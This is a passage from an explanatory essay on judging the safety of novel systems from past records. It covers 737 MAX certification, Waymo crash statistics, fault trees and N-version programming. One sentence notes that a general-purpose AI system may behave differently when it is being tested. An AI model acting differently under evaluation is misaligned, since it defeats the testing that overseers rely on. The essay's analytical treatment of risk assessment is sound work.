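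Starting again from zero is very cautious when an update changes almost nothing. Strigini mentions later work with colleagues that allows for a change in the car or its use, but says that strong claims remain hard to prove. Small updates can also add up. For *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk* (2024), Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart interviewed five people who work on AI in medical devices and vehicles, including a former regulator. They found no clear way to stop a series of minor, planned changes from amounting to a substantial one that should have needed new approval. Five interviews are too few to show how often this happens, but the problem follows from judging each update only against the version before it.

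New places and users change $P$, even for simple machines. John Downer, who studies technology and risk at the University of Bristol, writes in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) that the American army had reliability data for its infantry rifles, but humidity and changes in soldiers' discipline made much of it invalid in Vietnam. One of the companies Crabtree and colleagues interviewed makes software that screens medical images for disease. In Scotland, a small team does the screening under tight control. In England, images pass through several grades of staff, and the software's sensitivity and false-alarm rate depended on where in that sequence the health service put it.

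A fault shared by a whole fleet may also do far more harm than the same fault in one machine. The cyber-security expert in the interviews described attacking a car's braking system so that its learned component could no longer detect the state of the brakes. The car stopped, which seems sensible. But the expert asked what would happen if 40 million vehicles did the same within an hour, and had no idea how an engineer could sign off such a system.

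### A small share of unfamiliar use

A new condition can dominate the risk even if the system rarely meets it. Suppose a driverless car has a long record on dry roads, with a failure rate of $\lambda$. The company then introduces it in a city where 1 per cent of driving is on ice, and on ice it fails 1,000 times as often. Its new rate is

$$\lambda_{\text{future}} = 0.99\,\lambda + 0.01 \times 1{,}000\,\lambda = 10.99\,\lambda$$

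A car might cause one death per 100 million miles on dry roads. If 1 per cent of its driving then took place in other conditions, and that 1 per cent produced 91 per cent of its failures, its overall rate would rise about elevenfold, to 11 deaths per 100 million miles.

If a share $\varepsilon$ of future use falls in a condition where the failure rate is $k$ times the rate elsewhere, the overall rate rises by a factor of $1 + \varepsilon(k-1)$. If $k$ is 1,000 on ice, the overall rate doubles once ice makes up about 0.1 per cent of the driving. A record from dry roads puts no limit on $k$, however many miles it covers.

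The company would learn much more by driving on ice. The overall rate stays below double the dry rate as long as the car fails no more than about 100 times as often on ice. If the dry rate is one death per 100 million miles, the testers need to show a rate below one per million miles on ice. That takes about three million miles without a death, which is 1 per cent of the distance needed to show the dry rate on dry roads.

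This only works for conditions that someone has thought of. Others may be missing from the record by chance. If a situation comes up once in a million miles on average, a record of a million miles has about a 37 per cent chance of not including it, and nothing in the record would show that it was missing.

### Which past cases count?

A new airliner, like a driverless taxi, belongs to many reference classes, from the class of all airliners to the class of those with the same flight-control software, which may have no other members. A wider class provides more data, but its aircraft may differ greatly from the new one. Choosing the right class is known as the reference class problem. Statistics alone cannot solve it, because the best class is the one whose members share the new system's causes of failure, and nobody fully knows those causes when the system is novel.

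Littlewood and Strigini distinguish two sources of error in predicting how a new product will perform from the record of a class of earlier products. The first is that only a sample of the class has been observed. The second is that the new product may not belong to the class, because it has some important feature that the earlier products lacked. A larger sample reduces the first error but not the second. They ask whether software that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to software that carries out the pilot's control movements, and they knew of no convincing way to measure the similarity.

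They then show how little a good track record proves even if the products are similar. Suppose a company has used the same development method for $n$ systems, and all of them turned out to be as reliable as required. Let $p$ be the method's chance of success on each project, with every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. After $n$ successes in $n$ independent trials, the posterior is $(n+1)p^n$, and the probability that the next project succeeds is its average:

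$$\int_0^1 p\,(n+1)\,p^n\,dp = \frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

The chance that the next system falls short is therefore $1/(n+2)$. After five successes it is 1 in 7, and after ten it is 1 in 12. The company would need 998 successes to bring it down to 1 in 1,000. A system that falls short is less reliable than required, perhaps by a little and perhaps by a lot, and won't necessarily crash. But in Strigini's example of newly certified airliners, a 10 per cent chance of having one of the bad models accounted for almost all of the passenger's risk, and the 1 in 12 chance that remains after ten successes is nearly as large.

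Someone with good reason to trust the method could start with a more favourable prior, but their confidence would then come mostly from that reason, and one more success would add little. Littlewood and Strigini think their assumptions are, if anything, too generous. The projects are probably less alike than the formula requires, and few companies have good evidence that their earlier systems were as reliable as they needed to be.

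### How airliners became reliable

Airliners seem to contradict this. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, approves each new type before it carries passengers, and nobody can test its critical systems beforehand for the billion hours that the reliability target implies. Yet large airliners have mostly turned out to be about as reliable as predicted. Downer cites an estimate that a person who took a random flight every day would have to fly for 19,000 years to reach an even chance of dying in a crash.

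Officially, the predictions come from tests of components and calculations that combine the results. Downer doubts that these methods could be accurate enough. For example, testers fire freshly killed birds into an engine from a cannon to find out whether it can survive hitting birds in flight. Engineers still argue about which birds to use, how many and at what speed. For most machines, a rough match between test and reality is good enough, but a very small mismatch can make a claim of one failure in a billion hours wrong.

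Downer argues that, in practice, regulators rely on the service history of earlier aircraft. They check that the changes in a new design won't make things worse, then expect about the same reliability as before. He calls the process "actuarial more than it is predictive". It works because manufacturers change their designs very slowly. They waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting them in airliners, even though both promised large fuel savings. The industry also investigates its accidents at great expense and corrects the design, and the corrections stay useful because the next aircraft is so similar. For example, airliners have oval windows because two De Havilland Comets broke up in the 1950s after cracks started at the corners of their rectangular windows, a problem that pressure tests had missed.

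Many people in the industry instead credit strict certification and backup systems. Airliners have had all of these advantages at once, so it is hard to tell from their record which mattered most. Concorde helps separate them because it went through certification but was radically new. It flew at more than twice the speed of other airliners, with an unusual wing, special alloys and a higher cruising altitude. The 14 that entered service made about 50,000 flights in 27 years and had one fatal crash, near Paris in July 2000.

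Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners and that regulators were wrong about its safety. The evidence points that way, but it is thin because it rests on one fatal crash in 50,000 flights. Concorde had a perfect record until then. If the true rate had been one fatal crash in 10 million flights, the chance of a crash in that many flights would have been only about 1 in 200. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate runs from about one crash in two million flights to one in 9,000.

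It is also hard to decide which designs count as stable. Downer treats the move to composite materials as a cautious step, but mentions a study in which many aviation engineers described it as radical. If people call a change small only after it has gone well, they can't use the theory to foresee problems with the next one. Regulators have to make this judgment in advance. Downer says in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that they can demand more scrutiny for new designs than for light modifications of old ones, but can't define exactly what a light modification is.

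### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX appeared to have a long history. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes it as the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967. The FAA approved it in March 2017 by amending the existing certificate. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, 17 months after the type entered service, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

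The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by adjusting the tail. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, describes how MCAS worked in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS acted when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. On both flights that crashed, the sensor on the captain's side gave a false high reading. On the Indonesian flight, the tail automatically moved to push the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes.

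Boeing had considered the hazard of MCAS acting when it shouldn't, and classed it as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and follow a standard procedure. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but did not simulate a faulty sensor. In the real flights, the false sensor reading also made the control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

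These assumptions also came from earlier aircraft. Boeing told the NTSB that it used them for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance. Indonesian investigators later found that the assumptions, combined with the repeated activations, had "turned out to be incorrect", according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that the investigators also listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors. In its own review, the FAA (2022) listed that reliance as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second.

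The record of earlier 737s was good evidence about the many parts they shared with the MAX. It provided almost no evidence about how crews would cope with MCAS and a false sensor reading, because the earlier aircraft did not have MCAS. Littlewood and Strigini had warned in 1993 that strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to a part that was not designed to take it. On the MAX, new engines changed the aerodynamics, and Boeing corrected that with MCAS, software that depended on a sensor and on how pilots would react. The change was small compared with the whole aircraft, but it affected how several parts worked together.

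A count of accidents would also have recorded the last warning as a successful flight. On the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight, the same fault occurred with a different crew, who switched off the electric trim, adjusted the tail by hand and landed safely.

The MAX supports Downer's view that an old record loses its value when the design changes. But it doesn't show that the danger was impossible to foresee, since engineers could have used an ordinary analysis to check what would happen if the one sensor failed. The House committee's staff blamed faulty assumptions, a lack of openness at Boeing and very poor oversight by the FAA, and Downer himself calls the design faults avoidable. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. If so, the rules allowed an inherited record and assumptions to be used instead of evidence about the new part.

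### When understanding can replace experience

Engineers will open a new bridge to traffic even though that bridge has no record, because they know why bridges stand. They have measured how much load the steel can bear, they can calculate how the structure spreads it, and they add a margin for error. They also know which changes matter, so they worry about salt and heavier lorries but not about the colour of the paint. This knowledge doesn't solve Hume's problem of induction, since steel might lose its strength tomorrow, but it gives them a good reason to expect the past to carry over. Anyone who says that the past never predicts the future has to explain why engineering works so well.

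Only some of this reasoning applies to conventional software. A programmer can find the leap-year fault by reading the code, without waiting four years for it to appear. But the methods that make a bridge safe depend on gradual change. A beam that holds 100 tonnes will normally hold 90, while a program can work for inputs of 99 and 101 and fail for 100. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no single measure of stress that engineers could raise beyond normal levels in a test, so they can't add a safety margin in the same way.

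Learned software is harder still to understand. Engineers from aviation, rail and car companies explain the difference in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021). A learned program's behavior depends largely on its training data, rather than on instructions as in a conventional program, and those data are only a sample of the inputs it could meet. An engineer who reads a neural network's code therefore learns little about what it will do with an unusual image.

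Johnson (2018), in *The Increasing Risks of Risk Assessment*, sees this as a threat to the whole practice of risk assessment. For more than forty years, engineers have used the likelihood and consequences of an accident to decide where to spend limited resources. Johnson argues that both become hard to reason about when a control system must respond to a novel situation using past training data. Johnson still tries to keep risk assessment as a tool, despite the announcement of its "death" in the earlier talk. Other safety researchers are also adapting it, including Chambers (2025), whose *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* deals with autonomous systems in British industry.

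Johnson's argument is strongest for systems that must act in situations unlike their training, and weaker for a learned system that stays within familiar limits. If the software no longer changes, and testers draw their cases at random from the same mix of inputs that it will receive in use, the zero-failure bound applies even if nobody understands how the software works. When the inputs change, someone has to understand the software to judge whether the old results still apply.

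Developers can make a record more relevant by restricting how the system changes or how it is used. Delseny and colleagues consider only software that finishes learning before it enters service, which they regard as a reasonable first step towards certification. A medical-device company's research director, interviewed by Crabtree and colleagues, described a firm that wanted to sell image-reading software for any camera. The American medical regulator asked what the firm had tested it with, and approved it only for that model of camera. Such limits are much harder to set for a general-purpose AI system, because users can ask it almost anything and it may behave differently when it is being tested.

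Even with the right camera, a new image can differ from the training data, for example because there is dust on the lens or the patient moves. The company's answer was to have the software output "I don't know" for uncertain images and pass them to a person. This only helps if the software detects when it is uncertain, and the cyber-security expert had found it quite easy to push learned systems outside their expected margins of error. In the version the research director described, the software handled about 90 per cent of the images, and some customers complained about having to check the rest.

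## What does the largest driverless-car record establish?

A taxi company can limit how its software is used more easily, because it decides where the cars go. Waymo runs driverless taxis in the parts of cities it has chosen. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, and no other company has published a record that large.

Waymo publishes an online comparison of this record with human driving and updates it every few months. In the latest release, from September 2026, its cars were in 95 per cent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone than human drivers would have been over the same distance. They were in 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused any injury. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault or whether the injured person was in the Waymo, in another vehicle or on foot.

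The two percentages rest on very different amounts of evidence. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over that distance, but they had about 183. They would have had about 58 crashes with a death or serious injury, but they had three. If the human rate is right, the 95 per cent interval for the second reduction is about 85 to 99 per cent. Some serious crashes may be missing from the count, because Waymo counts an injury as serious only if a police report lists it as serious, and marks a crash as "unknown" if it has not yet obtained the report. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95 to 90 per cent.

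### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which covers every crash with an alleged injury. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and state estimates of miles driven. It includes only passenger vehicles in the counties where its taxis operate, and leaves out freeways.

Waymo then makes two adjustments. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate by about 47 per cent. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and the estimated reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82 to 74 per cent. The 32 per cent is a national estimate that may not hold in these cities. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, which people are more likely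 to report.

The other adjustment is for location. Crowded districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, and taxis spend much of their time in them. If $w_j$ is the share of Waymo's miles in district $j$, and $h_j$ is the human crash rate there, the benchmark is

$$b = \sum_j w_j\,h_j$$

This is the rate human drivers would have if they spread their driving over the city as Waymo does. The adjustment accounts for location, but other differences remain. For example, crash rates are higher late at night, and Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the human mileage is available only as an annual average.

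### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 federal crash reports from all driverless-car companies between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates, leaving 977 separate incidents. The researchers discarded about a quarter of these because a person was driving, the car was not on a public road, or there had been no real crash, such as when a parking-gate arm touched the car.

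They read the remaining 736 descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 22 per cent. Removing minor crashes from the driverless-car data avoids having to estimate how many human crashes go unreported.

Sixty-four of the reportable crashes involved a Waymo without a human driver. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas and years. The Waymo rate is 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval from 60 to 75.

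The researchers' judgement about which incidents were reportable is subjective, and could have favoured Waymo. The federal data record police involvement in 16 per cent of the incidents they considered too minor to report. If that share also holds for Waymo's driverless cars, and all of those incidents belong in the count, Waymo's rate rises to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44 per cent below the human rate. The researchers think their count is more likely to be too high, because they found police involvement in only 68 per cent of the incidents they judged definitely reportable.

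The results varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 3 per cent higher in Austin. The Austin figure comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. Its exact 95 per cent interval runs from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it, so the figure is almost no evidence either way. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports an injury crash rate there 84 per cent below the benchmark.

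### Why the two sets of figures differ

The IIHS reduction of 68 per cent is smaller than Waymo's 82 per cent mainly because it includes crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's. But the human crash rates used in the two analyses are very different. The table gives injury crashes per million miles, first from Waymo's analysis and then from the IIHS study.

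| City | Waymo cars, to June 2026 | Human benchmark, adjusted | Waymo cars, 2021–2024 | Human drivers, whole urban area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0 | 1.42 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | – | – |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, unreported crashes account for nearly all of the difference between the IIHS and Waymo human crash rates. Raising the IIHS rates by 47 per cent, as Waymo does, gives 1.96 and 2.54, very close to Waymo's benchmarks. The same increase gives 1.87 in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 3.6 times as high.

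Much of that gap probably comes from geography. The IIHS human rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the city of San Francisco, where the streets are busier. The IIHS comparison is therefore likely to understate Waymo's advantage there. But Waymo's claim of a 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco depends heavily on its adjustment for location. The comparison in the table least favourable to Waymo is between the broader count of its own injury crashes, 0.67, and the lower human rate, 1.27, which still gives a 47 per cent reduction. Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on all of these comparisons, but the size of the reduction is much less certain in San Francisco than in Phoenix.

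The two analyses are not fully independent, because both rely on Waymo's crash reports and on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Waymo is legally required to file the crash reports, though, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

### Deaths

Neither analysis gives a useful comparison for deaths. Waymo says its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The IIHS study found no fatal crashes, but its data stop at the end of 2024.

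Published reports describe two fatal crashes since then in the five areas Waymo analyses. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*. One person died, and NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Another vehicle then hit and killed the motorcyclist and drove away, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces the federal record, which lists a fatality and shows that the automated system was engaged.

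There is no official total, so the count of two fatal crashes could be too low. It is unlikely to be far too low. Waymo has had three crashes classed as causing a death or serious injury, so at most one more of those could have been fatal, although the crashes still marked "unknown" could include others.

An exact Poisson interval shows which crash rates are compatible with a count this small. Its upper end is the average at which two or fewer crashes would have only a 2.5 per cent chance, and its lower end is the average at which two or more would have that chance. For a count of two, these averages are 7.22 and 0.242. Dividing by 271.3 million miles gives

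$$\frac{0.242}{2.713} \approx 0.09 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{7.22}{2.713} \approx 2.7 \quad\text{fatal crashes per 100 million miles}$$

The best single estimate of Waymo's rate is 0.74, which is not directly comparable to the national rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles because the units differ. The national rate counts each death once and divides by the miles driven by all vehicles. Waymo's count includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, even if several other vehicles were also involved. For example, if two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles.

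Waymo's fatal-crash rate can be compared with the number of human drivers involved in fatal crashes per mile. The IIHS data include 4,895 such drivers over 222 billion miles off the freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. Waymo's cars were in two, but the human rate lies inside the interval for Waymo's rate, and drivers with the human rate would be in two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time. If Waymo's cars were in a third fatal crash, the comparable figure is the chance of three or fewer, which is about 15 per cent. The record therefore suggests, but does not establish, that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers over the same distance.

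The benchmark of 2.2 may also be too high. It covers 2021 to 2024, and American roads have since become less deadly. Waymo's cars also seem to drive more on slow streets, where crashes are less likely to kill. In the IIHS data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. The researchers could not correct for this because they had no mileage data by speed limit.

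Kalra and Paddock's benchmark required 275 million miles for a fleet without a death, but people have died in the 271.3 million miles on record. Allowing for two deaths raises the required distance to about $6.3/F$, or 578 million miles at the same benchmark. Waymo has driven less than half of that. At its current estimated rate, about two more fatal crashes would occur before it reached that distance, which would raise the requirement again. Another fatal crash has already happened outside the five areas. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man, who was then thrown against a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

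The Waymo in San Francisco was standing still, and the one in Tempe was hit from behind. If neither crash counts as a failure, the zero-failure bound limits the rate of fatal crashes caused by Waymo's cars to about 1.1 per 100 million miles. That bound should then be compared with the rate of fatal crashes that human drivers *cause*, which must be below 2.2 because many drivers in fatal crashes did nothing wrong.

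Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that had occurred between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are a good reason to expect fewer deaths from speeding or drunkenness. They provide no evidence about fatal mistakes that only software would make, because the sample contained only crashes that people had caused.

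### Disputes about the comparison

The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car could beat it and still drive worse than a careful person. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a driverless car "safe", but they defend the average as a description of how people drive. Waymo agrees that comparisons with sober drivers or professional taxi drivers would be useful, but says nobody has the mileage data to make them. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90 per cent fewer than recent human-driven models, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference.

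Another complication is that about half of the Waymos in the IIHS sample's crashes were empty, which left fewer people to be hurt. Of the empty cars' crashes, 81 per cent damaged only property, compared with 55 per cent for occupied cars. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated were also 82 per cent less common. This is a strong reply, but it does not show how much injuries would fall if every car were occupied.

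Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, reports that safety advocates consider the crash data incomplete. A car that blocks an ambulance or an intersection may do serious harm without touching anything, so it never enters a crash count. Waymo also excludes crashes in which its car was not hit, even if the car may have contributed, and those in which it was legally parked. Waymo notes that police data omit such vehicles too. That makes the comparison fair for collisions, but neither dataset would show whether driverless cars cause trouble without contact more often than people do.

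The crash counts include collisions with a Waymo that stops unexpectedly. These matter because rear-end crashes make up nearly half of the injury crashes Waymo's cars still have. The cars had 88 rear-end injury crashes, against a benchmark of 169, but only 15 crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against a benchmark of 404. In the IIHS data, Waymos in two-vehicle crashes ran into the car ahead twice and were hit from behind 13 times. Their rate of being hit from behind was 40 per cent below the human rate, but the difference could be due to chance. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

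Citywide injury and death totals can't test Waymo's claim. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not in the Vision Zero Toolbox Data* (2026) objects that the cities where Waymo operates have not become safer. Traffic injuries in San Francisco went from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and pedestrian deaths in Phoenix rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023. But in 2023, Waymo drove only about one in every 3,700 miles on the Phoenix area's roads, excluding freeways. Even if its cars had never crashed, the effect would have been too small to see in the city's totals.

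The same totals do show that a small fleet can have done little for public safety so far. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argues that even if the technology proves less dangerous, there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. Waymo replies that cities can pursue those as well. A more accurate crash rate would not settle this dispute, because it is about priorities.

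Waymo says that "at least 841 people" avoided injuries, a number it gets by subtracting its injury crashes from the benchmark. This claim goes beyond its crash rates because it assumes that people would otherwise have driven the same miles, including those its cars drove empty. On Waymo's figures, the service reduces injury crashes if it drives fewer than about 5.6 miles for each human-driven mile it replaces. That seems likely for passengers who would have taken an ordinary taxi. But a ride that replaces a train journey puts another car on the road and probably adds risk. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or even reverse the benefit.

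### New cities, new software and other companies

The move to Atlanta tested whether the record carries over to a new city. In its first analysis of Atlanta, Waymo (2026) reported 86 per cent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark over 5.4 million miles, close to what one would have predicted from the other four areas. Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan's transport institute, said this consistency supports the conclusions. Atlanta had no crashes with a death or serious injury, but human drivers would be expected to have only 1.2 over that distance, and would have none about 30 per cent of the time.

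Success in Atlanta is a reason for optimism about similar cities, but less so about Denver, where Waymo said in July 2026 that it would soon drive without a human behind the wheel. According to Waymo's page, none of the cities in the record has appreciable snowfall, so the record leaves out driving in snow, which could account for most of the risk in Denver. The company also plans to open in London and Munich, where traffic rules and road layouts differ, and has begun testing its sixth-generation system in a new Hyundai.

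The record also combines many versions of the software. An earlier Waymo data release covered 170.7 million miles to the end of 2025, so 37 per cent of the total came from the following six months. The results therefore mostly describe recent versions, but they do not include a separate crash rate for the current one. Waymo says that dividing the miles by version would leave too few per version for firm conclusions. It evaluates each version by other means before release, then uses the crash record to check whether that evaluation works.

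The system also includes remote workers, who can provide information when a car requests it in a confusing situation. The record covers cars that had this help available, so anyone using it to forecast the safety of a much larger fleet has to assume that the help will remain as good.

The record provides almost no evidence about the safety of other companies' cars. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily. General Motors' Cruise had 41 reportable crashes without a driver in the car before it stopped driverless operations in October 2023. The researchers could describe those crashes in detail, but without Cruise's mileage they could not compare its crash rate with Waymo's or that of human drivers.

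## Can a model of accidents supply the missing probability?

Unlike Cruise, which had crashes on record but no published mileage, nuclear engineers in the early 1970s knew how long their reactors had run but had not yet seen a commercial reactor melt its core. A few hundred reactor-years without a meltdown could not show that meltdowns were rare enough, so the engineers tried to calculate the probability from a model of how a meltdown could happen. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, calculates the risk of a whole system from modelled accident sequences and the probabilities of their steps.

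### Fault trees and shared causes

Analysts build the model from two kinds of diagram, which use the same logic in opposite directions, as Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) explain in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. An event tree starts with one event, such as a power cut, and works forward to its possible consequences. A fault tree starts with an unwanted outcome and works back to the failures that could produce it. An "and" gate joins failures that must all occur to cause the next step, and an "or" gate joins failures that can each cause it alone.

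Suppose a reactor has two channels that can each shut it down, and each channel fails once in 1,000 demands. The shutdown fails only if both channels fail, so they join at an "and" gate. If the failures are independent and $q$ is the chance that one channel fails, the chance that both fail is

$$q^2 = (10^{-3})^2 = 10^{-6}$$

If a shutdown is needed once every ten years, it will fail about once in ten million years. Nobody could observe a rate that low, but engineers can measure every number used to calculate it. For example, a few thousand demands are enough to test one channel.

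The weak point is the assumption of independence. A flood can drown both channels, or one technician can set both gauges wrongly. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, the failure of several parts for one shared reason. If a share $\beta$ of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable both, the chance of losing the shutdown is

$$\beta q + \big((1-\beta)\,q\big)^2$$

If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, the system's probability of failure is $0.0001 + 0.00000081$, or about 1 in 10,000. That is about a hundred times higher than in the first calculation, even though nine tenths of each channel's failures are still independent.

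For shared causes to add no more than one in a million to the system's failure probability, they would have to account for no more than 1 in 1,000 of a channel's failures. Showing that by experiment would take about three million demands without a shared failure. Under the zero-failure bound, testing the whole system for a failure probability of one in a million would take the same number of demands, so the model saves no testing unless engineers have another reason to believe that the channels fail independently.

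The diagrams also simplify real systems. A valve in a fault tree is either open or closed, but a real valve may leak, and a real fire may be small or large. Lewis and colleagues estimate that a real system has perhaps billions of possible paths from beginning to end, so analysts have to choose which ones to include.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Duplicating hardware works well against random breakdowns. If engineers put the copies in separate boxes with separate power supplies, they can reasonably assume that physical faults will occur independently. Copies of a program share all its faults, so some engineers have separate teams write different versions from the same specification and combine their outputs by voting. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its slats and flaps.

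Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst succeeded on more than 99 per cent of the inputs.

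More than one version failed on 1,255 of the inputs. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that this would have happened on about 126. Eight versions failed together on two inputs. In an extreme case, one version failed on 97 inputs and two others each failed on 94 of those 97, so all three must have failed together at least 91 times. If those three had failed independently, the chance of their failing together even once would have been about 1 in 14,000.

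The programmers had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others. The students gave surprisingly similar answers to a questionnaire about what they had found difficult.

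Hard inputs alone can produce shared failures, even if the programmers have nothing in common. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, every version fails on a tenth of those, and none fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Two versions written independently would both fail on $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$ of inputs, which is 1 in 10,000 instead of the one in a million expected if their failures were independent.

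The experiment used student programmers and a single problem, and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. Supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some had described it inaccurately. The original paper claimed only that separate versions may be less reliable together than the assumption of independence predicts, not that they are useless. Other researchers' experiments confirmed this, according to *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), an earlier version of Butler and Finelli's argument about testing times.

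Butler and Finelli show how much a calculated failure rate can depend on this assumption. In their example, three versions vote, and each is wrong on one run in a million. If they fail independently, two or more are wrong together on about $3p^2$ of runs, where $p$ is one version's failure probability. At one run per second, the system fails with a probability of

$$3 \times (10^{-6})^2 \times 3{,}600 \approx 10^{-8} \text{ per hour}$$

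Without independence, they say, the probability could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. The chance that two versions fail together then has to be measured, because it can't be calculated from their separate failure rates. But for the whole system to fail less than once in a billion hours, each pair must also fail together less often than that, and testing for that takes as long as testing the system.

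A long test without a joint failure can also mislead. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would have a 92 per cent chance of finding no joint failure. Engineers who took that result as proof that the versions fail independently would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low. No feasible experiment can therefore confirm independence at the failure rates that aircraft require, although experiments can refute it in ordinary software.

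Cost used to be another obstacle to the technique. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions much cheaper, and that people have begun experimenting with many versions written from the same specification. The versions still have to fail on different inputs to be useful, and those written by one model may well share the same mistakes.

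### The Reactor Safety Study

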